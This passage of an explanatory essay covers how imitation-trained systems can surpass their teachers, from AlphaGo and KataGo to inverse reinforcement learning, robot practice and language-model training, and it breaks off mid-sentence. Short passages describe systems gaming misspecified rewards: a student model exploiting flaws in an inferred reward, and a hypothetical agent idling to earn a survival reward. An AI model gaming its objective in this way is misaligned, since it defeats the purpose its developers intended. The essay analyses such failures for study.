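A gap of 412 points means the network would be expected to score only about 9% against Stockfish. The network also earned a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which shows that it played at grandmaster level against people. That rating doesn't show whether the network surpassed its teacher, rated 2711, because Stockfish did not play the humans and the same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess.

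A chess engine like Stockfish is nearly the opposite of the error-prone expert in Proposition 3. It is probably consistent enough that there are few random errors to remove, so a model trained to copy it gains little from always playing the move the model ranks highest. The model also has to estimate in a single step what Stockfish works out by examining future moves, and inaccurate estimates can lose it games. Enlarging the network helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the model's tournament rating from 2025 to 2259, but doubling the larger network's size added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining gap may take a different design or better training, not just a larger network.

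## How did Go and chess programs pass the humans they learned from?

The chess programs that copied strong players were weaker than those players, but Go seems to show that a program can start from human games and become better than the people who played them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It had also learned from games against itself, and it looked ahead before each move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested these parts separately in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, which shows how far AlphaGo got by imitation alone.

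### What each part of AlphaGo added

The first part was a network that predicted strong players' moves. It trained for about three weeks on 28.4 million positions from games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the highest amateur ranks, on the online server KGS. On positions held back from training, its most accurate version chose the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best system from any other research group. Small gains in accuracy made it play much better. A version with 55.9% accuracy won 67% of its games against one with 55.4%.

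Even so, the network was weaker than the people it copied. Playing without looking ahead, it earned a rating of 1517 in a tournament among programs. Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on KGS, was rated 1298. One dan rank is worth about 230 points, so the network was near 3 dan by that measure. But it won only 55% of its games against Pachi, which suggests a rank closer to 2 dan.

The second part was the same network, trained further by reinforcement learning. It played 1.28 million games in one day against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made its moves slightly more likely if it had won and slightly less likely if it had lost. This strengthens some bad moves that occur in won games, but over many games good moves occur in wins more often than bad ones do. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one.

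Some of that gain may be the kind that a low temperature provides, because the improved network sampled its moves in these tests and reinforcement learning tends to concentrate the probabilities on a single move. The result doesn't show how the network would have done against an imitating network that always played its most probable move. The improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, compared with 11% for an earlier network that only imitated. But AlphaGo's imitating network won 55% even when Pachi ran four times as many simulations per move, so better imitation accounts for more than half of that improvement.

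The third part, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on the human games, it memorized them, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and all share one result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234. No archive of human games was large enough for this, but self-play can generate as many games as needed.

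The last part, search, combined the others. AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability that the imitating network gave it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly tries moves that a strong human would consider. As n(a) grows, the second term shrinks and the results count for more.

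When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", in which a small, fast network played the game to the end and the program counted the score. The rollout network predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it could choose a move in two millionths of a second. After all the simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

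The tournament gave these ratings to versions with different parts:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitating network, no search | 1517 |
| Search with imitating network and value network | 2177 |
| Search with imitating network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, without the imitating network | 2077 |
| Search with all three | 2890 |
| Search with all three, on many computers | 3140 |
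| Fan Hui, for comparison | 2908 |

The version rated 2416 had learned only from human moves, since it used nothing produced by self-play. Looking ahead and counting the score at the end of each rollout had raised its rating by about 900 points. At 230 points per rank, that took it from about 3 dan to about 7 dan, within the range of the players it had copied. It would still be expected to score only about 6% against Fan Hui. Adding the value network, which had learned from self-play, brought the program to his level.

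Imitation also contributed a lot. Without the imitating network, the full program was rated about 800 points lower, even though it still had a simpler move predictor to guide its search. Silver and colleagues also found that the imitating network guided the search better than the improved one, although the improved one was the stronger player. They suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning favors a single best one.

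These ratings apply to games played at about five seconds a move. Fan Hui was less outmatched than the formal result suggests, since he also played five faster, informal games against AlphaGo and won two.

### Learning from search instead of from people

In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it began with random moves and a single network that produced both move probabilities and a forecast of the winner. The program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

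(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's forecast of z. For each move a, π(a) is the share of simulations in which the search tried it, and p(a) is the network's probability for it.

The second term is the log loss used in behavioral cloning. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better moves to copy.

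Suppose a position has two sensible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, but judging by the positions the search reaches, A wins 45% of the time and B 60%. If c is 1, a search of 100 simulations tries A about 35 times and B about 65. Training moves the network's probabilities toward those proportions. If they match exactly, the next search tries A about 15 times and B about 85. The network now gives B the higher probability before any search, so later searches can use more of their simulations to explore what happens after B.

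The result depends on the estimates of 45% and 60%, which come from the network's own forecasts. If B were really the losing move, the same procedure would still teach the network to play it. The forecasts are nearly useless at the start, but the rules determine the score at the end of every game, and training repeatedly adjusts the forecasts toward the actual results.

### The better predictor was the weaker player

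Silver and colleagues compared self-play directly with learning from people. They trained a second network of the same design on the human games from KGS and gave it the same kind of search. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, while the self-play network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

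The human-trained network also learned from the results of the human games to forecast winners, so this was not a test of pure imitation. According to the paper's text, it forecast the results of professional games better than the self-play network did, but the paper's table contradicts this, listing an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-play network.

A network that predicts expert moves more accurately can still play worse, because a prediction test, like any test of agreement with an expert, counts any different move as a mistake, even a better one. Among AlphaGo's networks trained to imitate people, the more accurate ones also played better, presumably because a move that no strong player would choose is usually bad. But a network trained to match people also learns the mistakes they share, while self-play discourages any habit that loses games.

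Good play and human play still overlap a great deal. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, matched 51.3% of the professionals' moves, although it had never seen a human game. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later came to prefer variations that had been unknown, so it clearly found good answers that its human predecessors had not. It didn't understand "ladders" until late in its training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

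After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5185 with search but only 3055 without it, so its strength still depended heavily on looking ahead. Even without search, its network was rated far above the first AlphaGo's network for imitating human players, which was rated 1517, though the newer network was also much larger and better designed.

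DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, counting a draw as zero. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes its play as superhuman but often hard for people to understand. Chess programs had already become superhuman by a different method. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with a formula that people had written by hand. The formula was much cruder than a grandmaster's judgment, but Deep Blue made up for this by searching thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did against Fan Hui.

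### Adding search to a copy of human play

Some programs look ahead but stay close to human habits, which puts them between an imitator like Maia and a program like AlphaGo Zero. Jacob and colleagues built some by adding search to three of the Maia chess networks and to a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The search used nearly the same formula as AlphaGo's, with only 50 simulations per move. A large value of the formula's constant c keeps the search close to the network's probabilities for human moves, and a small value lets it follow the estimated results. Those estimates came from networks trained on human games, so the programs used no self-play.

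With suitable settings, search made the networks better at predicting human moves. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the Maia trained on players rated about 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for the Go network. For the Maia trained on players rated about 1100, it rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. With some settings, a network using search predicted human moves better and won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. Both sides sampled their moves in those games, which probably made the network without search look weaker than it would have at a low temperature.

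The larger improvement for stronger players suggests that they look further ahead, which a network choosing its move in a single step can't fully reproduce. Jacob and colleagues note that the 1900 Maia plays worse than the players it learned from, even at a low temperature, except in very fast games that leave people little time to think. Much of what search adds to such a copy may therefore be a rough substitute for the player's own thinking. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, so we don't know whether any program outplayed the people it learned from.

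Go programs show a similar pattern. KataGo, a strong open-source program, learned mainly through self-play, but in July 2024 its developers added a separate network trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network can predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different historical periods. The program's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, says the network plays most like people of a chosen rank when it samples its moves without search, though it may start to fall short of players at the middle to high dan ranks. When it imitates weaker players, even a few simulations of search make it stronger than they are, because search solves tactical problems they would miss. KataGo's release notes compare the network without search to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" means looking ahead. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer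 recalls earlier imitation programs reaching 4 or 5 dan without search.

To make the human-style network stronger, the documentation suggests choosing each move with a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(utility / 0.5)

Utility is the KataGo search's estimate of how good the position is after the move. A loss of 0.5, or about 25 percentage points in the chance of winning, divides a move's weight by about 2.7.

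This can correct a mistake that a low temperature would make worse. In the trap position from the chess example, a copy near temperature zero always plays the tempting wrong move, which the player chose 70% of the time. If that move lowers the chance of winning by 25 percentage points compared with the best move, the formula raises the best move's share from 30% to about 54%. If the difference is 50 points, the share rises to about 76%. This correction came from KataGo's main network, which learned through self-play, and from the search, not from the player's games.

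The same formula makes it hard for the copy to play moves that its human sources hardly ever consider. Suppose people choose a move once in a thousand times, and it is the only one that turns a certain loss into a certain win. If we ignore the margin of victory, the copy would play it only about 5% of the time. A program that stays this close to human play can avoid many human mistakes, but it will rarely make discoveries like AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

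### Does Go show that human data is no ceiling?

Starting with human data does not limit a system to human-level performance if it goes on to learn from something else. AlphaGo Master, which started with human games and then improved through self-play, beat top professionals in all 60 of its online games in January 2017.

Imitation itself did not produce the superhuman play. The network trained to imitate human players was several ranks below them, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger than every earlier version without using any human games. Human games did provide a head start, since the program trained on them in the controlled comparison was stronger early in training.

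It is less clear whether the human games did lasting harm. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, because Master also used rollouts and handcrafted descriptions of the board.

AlphaGo Zero had to get its superhuman skill from the game itself. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into it: the exact rules, a method of scoring a finished game, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules work as a perfect simulator. They give the exact position that follows any move, so the program can try thousands of continuations without playing them in a real game. The score then shows who won, without anyone having to judge whether the moves were good.

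Most experts work without either of these. To train the dermatologist's copy this way, a clinic would need to know what happens to each patient both with and without a biopsy. It sees only one of the two, and if she leaves a melanoma alone, the clinic may not find out for months. It could build a simulator from old records, but some of the predictions would be wrong, and a search for the best predicted outcome tends to select options whose outcomes the simulator predicts too favorably. For a coach, even the score is uncertain, because people disagree about what a good session should achieve. A coach also can't repeat a conversation with the same client a thousand times to see which question works best.

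Go also offers little evidence about copying a single expert, because the versions before AlphaGo Zero learned from many players. DeepMind (2017) says they trained on thousands of amateur and professional games. The KGS collection has about 184 positions per game, so a player with 1,000 recorded games would supply less than 1% of the positions that trained the first imitating network. A program could still start by copying that player's games and then improve through self-play. It would probably become superhuman, since AlphaGo Zero did so after starting with random moves. But little of its strength would come from the player, and its play would probably resemble the player's less the longer it trained to win.

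## Can a system improve on one person's demonstrations outside board games?

A program can do better than the person it copies even without the rules and score of a game like Go, but only if engineers give it a goal other than matching the person's actions. They can try to work out what the person was attempting, estimate which changes would be improvements, or measure the results directly.

### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

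Suppose a delivery driver records several hundred trips, and an engineer wants a program that drives as well. Behavioral cloning would copy each turn of the wheel. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward that would explain the driving, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer can list, such as the minutes a trip takes and the number of hard stops:

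reward = w₁ × feature 1 + … + wₖ × feature k

The program starts with any policy and compares its average feature totals with the driver's. It then finds the weights that give the driver the largest advantage over every policy tried so far, and trains a new policy to score as high as possible under those weights. It repeats this until no choice of weights gives the driver more than a small advantage. Each round requires a complete training run, so the engineer needs a simulator or somewhere safe for the policy to practice.

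The method works because policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward under any weights. If the driver averages 30 minutes and 4 hard stops per trip, a policy with the same averages is just as good, whether someone cares only about speed or only about comfort. Abbeel and Ng prove that the program needs only a small number of rounds to find a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never identify that reward.

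This guarantee covers only a tie with the driver. A policy that averages 25 minutes and 6 hard stops might be better or worse than the driver, depending on the weights. A later algorithm can do better than the driver if the engineer also knows whether each feature is good or bad, which Dawes's random weights also required. If shorter trips and fewer hard stops are both improvements, then 27 minutes and 3 stops is better than the driver under any weights. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the program chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make that policy compare worst with the driver. The program can always tie by matching the driver's totals, so the best policy in this game is never worse than the driver. It is better whenever some policy improves on every feature at once.

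### One pilot's imperfect flights

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Stanford researchers Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) estimated the path that one expert pilot intended to fly when performing stunts with a radio-controlled helicopter, and then built a controller to follow it. The pilot, Garett Oku, flew each routine several times. He never flew one perfectly, but his errors differed from flight to flight.

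Averaging the flights moment by moment would not have recovered the intended path. Oku flew at a slightly different pace each time, so the helicopter might be upside down in one recording and nearly upright in another at the same instant, and the average could be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead treated each recording as a distorted view of a single hidden path:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

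The program estimated which moments in the different flights corresponded, then estimated the path that best explained all the flights. It used that path to improve the matching and repeated these steps many times. The path also had to be consistent with a model of how the helicopter moves.

The researchers added the kind of advice an instructor gives a beginner, such as that a good flip stays in one place and a good loop lies in a vertical plane. Oku had drifted during his flips, and the advice helped remove the drift from the estimated path. The estimated loops were also rounder and more consistent than his, although nobody had told the program that loops should be round.

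Matching the flights also improved the model of the helicopter's physics. During violent maneuvers, the general model's errors were as large as one to two times the acceleration of gravity, but they were similar each time the helicopter reached the same point in the routine, so the program could learn a correction for each part of the path. During flight, the controller replanned the next two seconds of movement 20 times a second.

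The controller flew the "tic-toc" on the first attempt, swinging the helicopter back and forth with its tail pointing down. Oku's demonstrations were essential because the researchers had repeatedly failed to get the helicopter to follow a tic-toc path they designed by hand. In the first complete airshow, the helicopter's typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 meters. This fell to 1.75 meters after the researchers used data from the controller's own flights to improve the physics model.

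Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report that the controller typically followed the intended path more consistently than Oku did, and that he agreed it flew better than he could in his demonstrations. The evidence is flight plots and Oku's opinion, not scores from independent judges. Measuring distance from the estimated path also favors the controller, because the researchers built it to follow that path. Still, Oku was well qualified to judge, and the path was an estimate of what he had been trying to do.

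The helicopter autopilot is one of the clearest cases of a system outperforming the one person it learned from, but it flew his maneuvers more accurately rather than inventing better ones. The Register's *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* suggested it would be more accurate to say that a human pilot had programmed an autopilot. The improvement resembles the clean-up effect in the early flight simulators, though it took much more engineering. If Oku had made all his loops too wide, the path estimated from them would probably have been too wide as well.

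Random errors are usually hard to remove from recordings of long tasks, because the recordings seldom include a run without mistakes. The helicopter was an exception because every flight followed the same routine. A flight that began badly could still provide good information about the end, and the physics model connected the parts. A doctor's conversations with patients follow no fixed routine, so recordings of them would have much less in common to align.

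### Extrapolating from worse to better

A different approach starts by comparing good and bad performances. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has ranked. A network gives each recorded run a total reward, R, and training adjusts the network so that the following formula predicts the ranking:

probability that run B is better than run A = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

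If demonstration A has a total reward of 1 and demonstration B has a total reward of 3, the formula gives an 88% chance that B is better. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with a higher total reward than any of the demonstrations. For example, if a player's ranked runs in a video game reached 100, 200 and 300 meters, a reward that increases with distance would explain the ranking. A program trained on that reward might reach 1,000 meters, although no demonstration went past 300.

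D-REX, from the same year, produces the ranking automatically. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random more and more often, and assumes that the more random versions perform worse. It can therefore learn from one person without anyone comparing performances, but it needs recordings of that person's actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that D-REX, like any method meant to surpass the expert, also needs an environment in which to practice.

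D-REX's assumption that a noisier copy performs worse is reasonable for a skilled driver, but it fails where a person does worse than chance. The dermatologist orders biopsies for only 10% of pale melanomas. A copy that chose at random whether to order a biopsy would catch 50% of them, but D-REX would rank it lower because it is noisier. The learned reward could then discourage biopsies of pale melanomas, which she should order more often.

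Language models allow a similar method without added noise, because developers can save a model before and after training. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a small model and used reinforcement learning to make one teacher for mathematics and another for programming. They then used each teacher to train a fresh copy of the original model, the student. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each word or part of a word.

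In ordinary distillation, the student tries to match those probabilities. Yang and colleagues instead had it go further in the direction in which training had moved the teacher. The ideal student gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(teacher) × [p(teacher) / p(original)]^(λ − 1)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary distillation. A larger λ favors answers that became more likely during the teacher's training.

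Suppose a problem has two possible answers. The original model gives the correct one a probability of 20%, and the teacher gives it 40%. The student's probability rises to 46% at λ = 1.25 and 52% at λ = 1.5. Lowering the temperature would instead make the wrong answer more likely, since the teacher still gives it 60%. Extrapolation can correct a common mistake because comparing the teacher with the original model shows that the teacher was learning to avoid it.

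The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests and three programming tests:

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student after extrapolation, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The gains over the teacher are small, at 2.0 and 0.9 percentage points, but the gain in mathematics doesn't seem to be due to an undertrained teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation. When Yang and colleagues trained one student on both teachers, it scored 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming, surpassing both teachers in their own subjects.

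The same small student still didn't match a much larger teacher, which scored 59.7% in mathematics. Extrapolation also helped in this case, but it only raised the student's score to 45.3%, from 42.6% with ordinary distillation.

The mathematics and programming teachers had improved through rewards for correct answers and working code. The student received no such rewards during distillation, but the difference between the teacher and the original model reflected them. A person's decisions don't come with a list of probabilities or a saved earlier version of the person. The dermatologist's records from her training might be a rough substitute for the earlier version, but the difference between them and her current decisions would also include any bad habits she had picked up since, and extrapolation would exaggerate those too.

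### Looking for something new

Some recent methods reward a program for reaching situations that the expert did not show. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on six Atari video games. The expert was a trained program, not a person, and the demonstration was only a tenth of its play before it lost its first life.

Their system adds three rewards. An imitation reward is higher when the play looks like the expert's. A curiosity reward is higher when a model trained on the demonstration predicts badly what will happen next, which usually means that the program has left familiar territory. An exploration bonus favors situations unlike the others the program has recently visited. The program never sees the game's score during training, and the researchers use it only for testing. They also tested versions without some of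 the rewards:

| Rewards used | Average score relative to the expert | Games in which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and imitation | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |

Most of the improvement evidently came from the curiosity reward. Adding the imitation reward to the other two raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33, but adding it to the curiosity reward alone lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. Results also varied greatly between training runs. In StarGunner, the full system averaged 25,361 points, compared with the expert's 22,495, but with a standard deviation of 38,557.

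Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tasks where seeking novelty is a good strategy. Many Atari games are like this, since a player who survives and makes progress keeps seeing new things. A surgeon or delivery driver who sought out unfamiliar situations would usually do worse. On four tasks with simulated robots and bodies, the full system had the highest average of any method compared, but its advantage was smaller. On one of the four, a walking task, it scored 998 and the curiosity method scored 997.

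### Practicing with a measured outcome

If someone can measure success, that measure defines what counts as better. The program can then start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo did.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested this combination on five simplified Atari games. Their program had a record of what happened in the experts' games but not of which buttons the experts had pressed, so it inferred those from similar moments in its own play, for which it also received the game's points. During training, it learned from both the experts' games and its own, and gave the experts' games more weight when the experts' actions seemed likely to earn more points. In Space Invaders, this weight rose during the first 1.5 million steps and was close to zero by the end of training at 5 million.

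The Space Invaders experts averaged 95 points. With 15,000 recorded moments from their games, the program reached 115 points, and with 100,000 it reached 186. Methods that only imitated the experts could not surpass them.

These experts were not very hard to beat, because they were programs whose training the researchers had deliberately stopped early. The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is more informative. With the same amount of training, adding the experts' games raised scores by 24–130% in four of the five games. It made little difference in the fifth, Freeway, where reinforcement learning alone found an excellent policy. The demonstrations sped up learning, while learning from points let the program surpass the demonstrators.

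Real robots gather experience more slowly. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model receives camera images and a written instruction, and produces arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, and then from demonstrations of the particular job.

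The company's method, RECAP, continues from there. The robot attempts the job, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done, with a failure counted as a very large number of steps. Comparing its predictions before and after a movement shows whether the movement helped. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80 instead of 90, the robot has gained 10 steps. If it predicts 95, the robot has lost 5.

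RECAP labels a movement as good if this gain is above a threshold for the task, and as bad otherwise. It always labels the operators' corrections as good. The robot's model then trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot works, the model always receives the "good" label, so it favors the kinds of movement that usually save time or prevent failure. Unlike a low temperature, this method can favor a good movement that is rare in the recordings.

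For espresso and the more varied laundry, this practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour and cut failures by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of successful jobs per hour by 50% without any corrections from operators. Training on boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with an operator ready to step in. The number of successful jobs per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

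These results compare the final robot with one that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practiced the job. Amin and colleagues wanted robots that were faster and more reliable than the people who operate them, but comparing the final robot with the imitating one cannot show whether they succeeded. The demonstrations also came from many people, so the results do not test learning from one expert. They do show that a robot that learns from measured outcomes can improve well beyond what it learned by imitation.

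This practice takes a lot of work, because people had to judge the attempts and reset the equipment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt may damage something or leave a robot unable to continue. A clinic could not let a program miss hundreds of melanomas so that it could learn from the results.

### When the demonstrations fit several goals

Any method that optimizes an inferred goal can infer the wrong one, because the same behavior can serve several different goals. Suppose the delivery driver never uses Mill Street because it passes a school. The engineer has listed only minutes and hard stops as features, so the program has no way to represent this reason. Using Mill Street cuts the average trip from 30 minutes to 24 and the hard stops from 4 to 2, so the program rates that route as better than the driver's.

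A behavioral clone would do better here because it would avoid Mill Street as the driver did, without needing a reason. Even with a 1% error rate, it might go past the school on only one trip in a hundred, whereas the optimizing program would do so whenever that route was faster. Imitation preserves a person's unexplained habits, including useful ones that optimization would discard because they don't help with the stated goal. The guarantee of doing no worse than the driver wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the features on the engineer's list.

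A ranking can also fit more than one reward. In the video game, the runs that went farthest probably also lasted longest, so a reward for distance and a reward for staying alive would both explain the ranking. But a program trained on the reward for staying alive might learn to stand somewhere safe and do nothing.

Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 improved the student, but raising it to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the student's scores. They suggest that the student was exploiting flaws in the inferred reward by favoring words whose probability had risen sharply for reasons unrelated to correctness. The student's answers also grew longer as λ increased, possibly because the inferred reward is biased toward length.

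Measuring the outcome directly reduces guesswork, but someone still has to define success. In one laundry experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. When the researchers counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. If the definition had not mentioned the collar, nothing in the training would have discouraged collar-down folds, and the robot might have become faster at making them.

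Keeping the program close to the demonstrations limits the damage from a wrong goal but also limits how far the program can improve. More recordings of the same trips would not help, because the driver would avoid Mill Street in all of them. The engineer would learn more by showing the driver the new route and asking what is wrong with it.

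## Does training on human text limit a model to human ability?

Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. Training adjusts the model to assign a high probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word, using the same log loss that trains the dermatologist's copy. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can write better than the people who wrote the text, partly because they are answering different questions: whether superhuman ability would help a model predict text, whether training produces that ability, and whether the model uses it when it writes.

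### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose someone posts a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes the product, 8,633, first. A model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. When the primes are very large, factoring their product is far harder than multiplying them.

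Writers also have information and time that the model lacks. A scientist writing a results section can look at the measurements, and a reporter can find out what happened that day, but the model has to predict their text without that information. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. Predicting which mistake a person will make may also take more understanding than making it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

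A fuller example comes from *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. He never discovered the laws of their motion, but his records helped Johannes Kepler do so. In the example, a model trained only on texts written by 1601 has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal.

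In an invented example, Brahe records positions to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. A model that continues the movement of the last few nights might narrow the next entry to 60 equally likely values, for a log loss of ln 60, or about 4.1. It would do especially badly when Mars appears to stop and move backward. A model that had worked out the orbits of Mars and the Earth might narrow the entry to 4 values, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.4. Training favors the second model, although nobody in 1601 knew the shape of those orbits. The remaining loss comes from small errors in Brahe's measurements. If his instrument always read slightly high, the best predictor would learn that error too.

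This doesn't contradict the proof that exact imitation can't beat its source. A perfect predictor's table would be exactly as accurate as Brahe's, but the predictor could make each entry in advance, whereas Brahe had to look at the sky first. The model would be better than Brahe at forecasting because his journal recorded a planet's positions as well as his opinions.

### Does training get that far?

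Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay accepted its conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Yudkowsky writes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter replied that being human has no fixed top score either, since a more intelligent person would do better at it. Another pointed out that nearly every task, including chess, leaves room for more skill than people have. This makes Yudkowsky's point true but modest, because it means only that the training task still rewards improvement beyond the human level.

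A task can reward an ability that training never produces. The book's website makes this distinction, and notes that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The reward may also be tiny. If one token in a billion is a position of Mars, cutting the loss on those tokens from 4.1 to 1.4 lowers the average loss by only 2.7 billionths. Almost any improvement in predicting ordinary sentences would lower it more, so a network of limited size may never learn to predict the planets' positions.

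A model may have an ability without showing it. If a user asks a purely predictive model to continue an essay on the planets written in 1600, the most likely continuation is what an astronomer of that time would have written. The model might have worked out the orbits from Brahe's table, but explaining them would be a poor prediction of how the essay continues. To get the better answer, the user would have to ask for something that depends on the orbits, such as the next line of the table.

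### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite position. David Silver led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They write that imitating people is enough to become competent at many tasks but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important ones. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs.

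Silver and Sutton also see a limit in training that rewards a model when an expert approves of its answer. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the model can't learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. They want "grounded" rewards based on what happened, such as whether the people who ate the cake liked it. For a health assistant, they suggest basing rewards on resting heart rate and hours of sleep.

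Silver and Sutton worry mainly that a model will inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. Silver and Sutton expect a model without such tests to become an echo chamber of existing knowledge. Sutton made the case again in a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

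AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more while working with a program that checks proofs. Like AlphaGo Zero, it could learn from attempts that no person had made.

Brahe's journal is a record of experience, so a model can get past Brahe's beliefs by reading it, much as Kepler did. Silver and Sutton's claim that a model trained on human text can't go beyond existing human knowledge is therefore too strong in principle. But the model is limited to what Brahe chose to observe. If two theories fit all his entries equally well, a model that can only read can't observe the part of the sky that would decide between them.

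### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

Most developers now train a model on human text, then give it problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This is a simple grounded reward, so it can be used to test whether experience takes a model beyond what it learned from people.

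Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is

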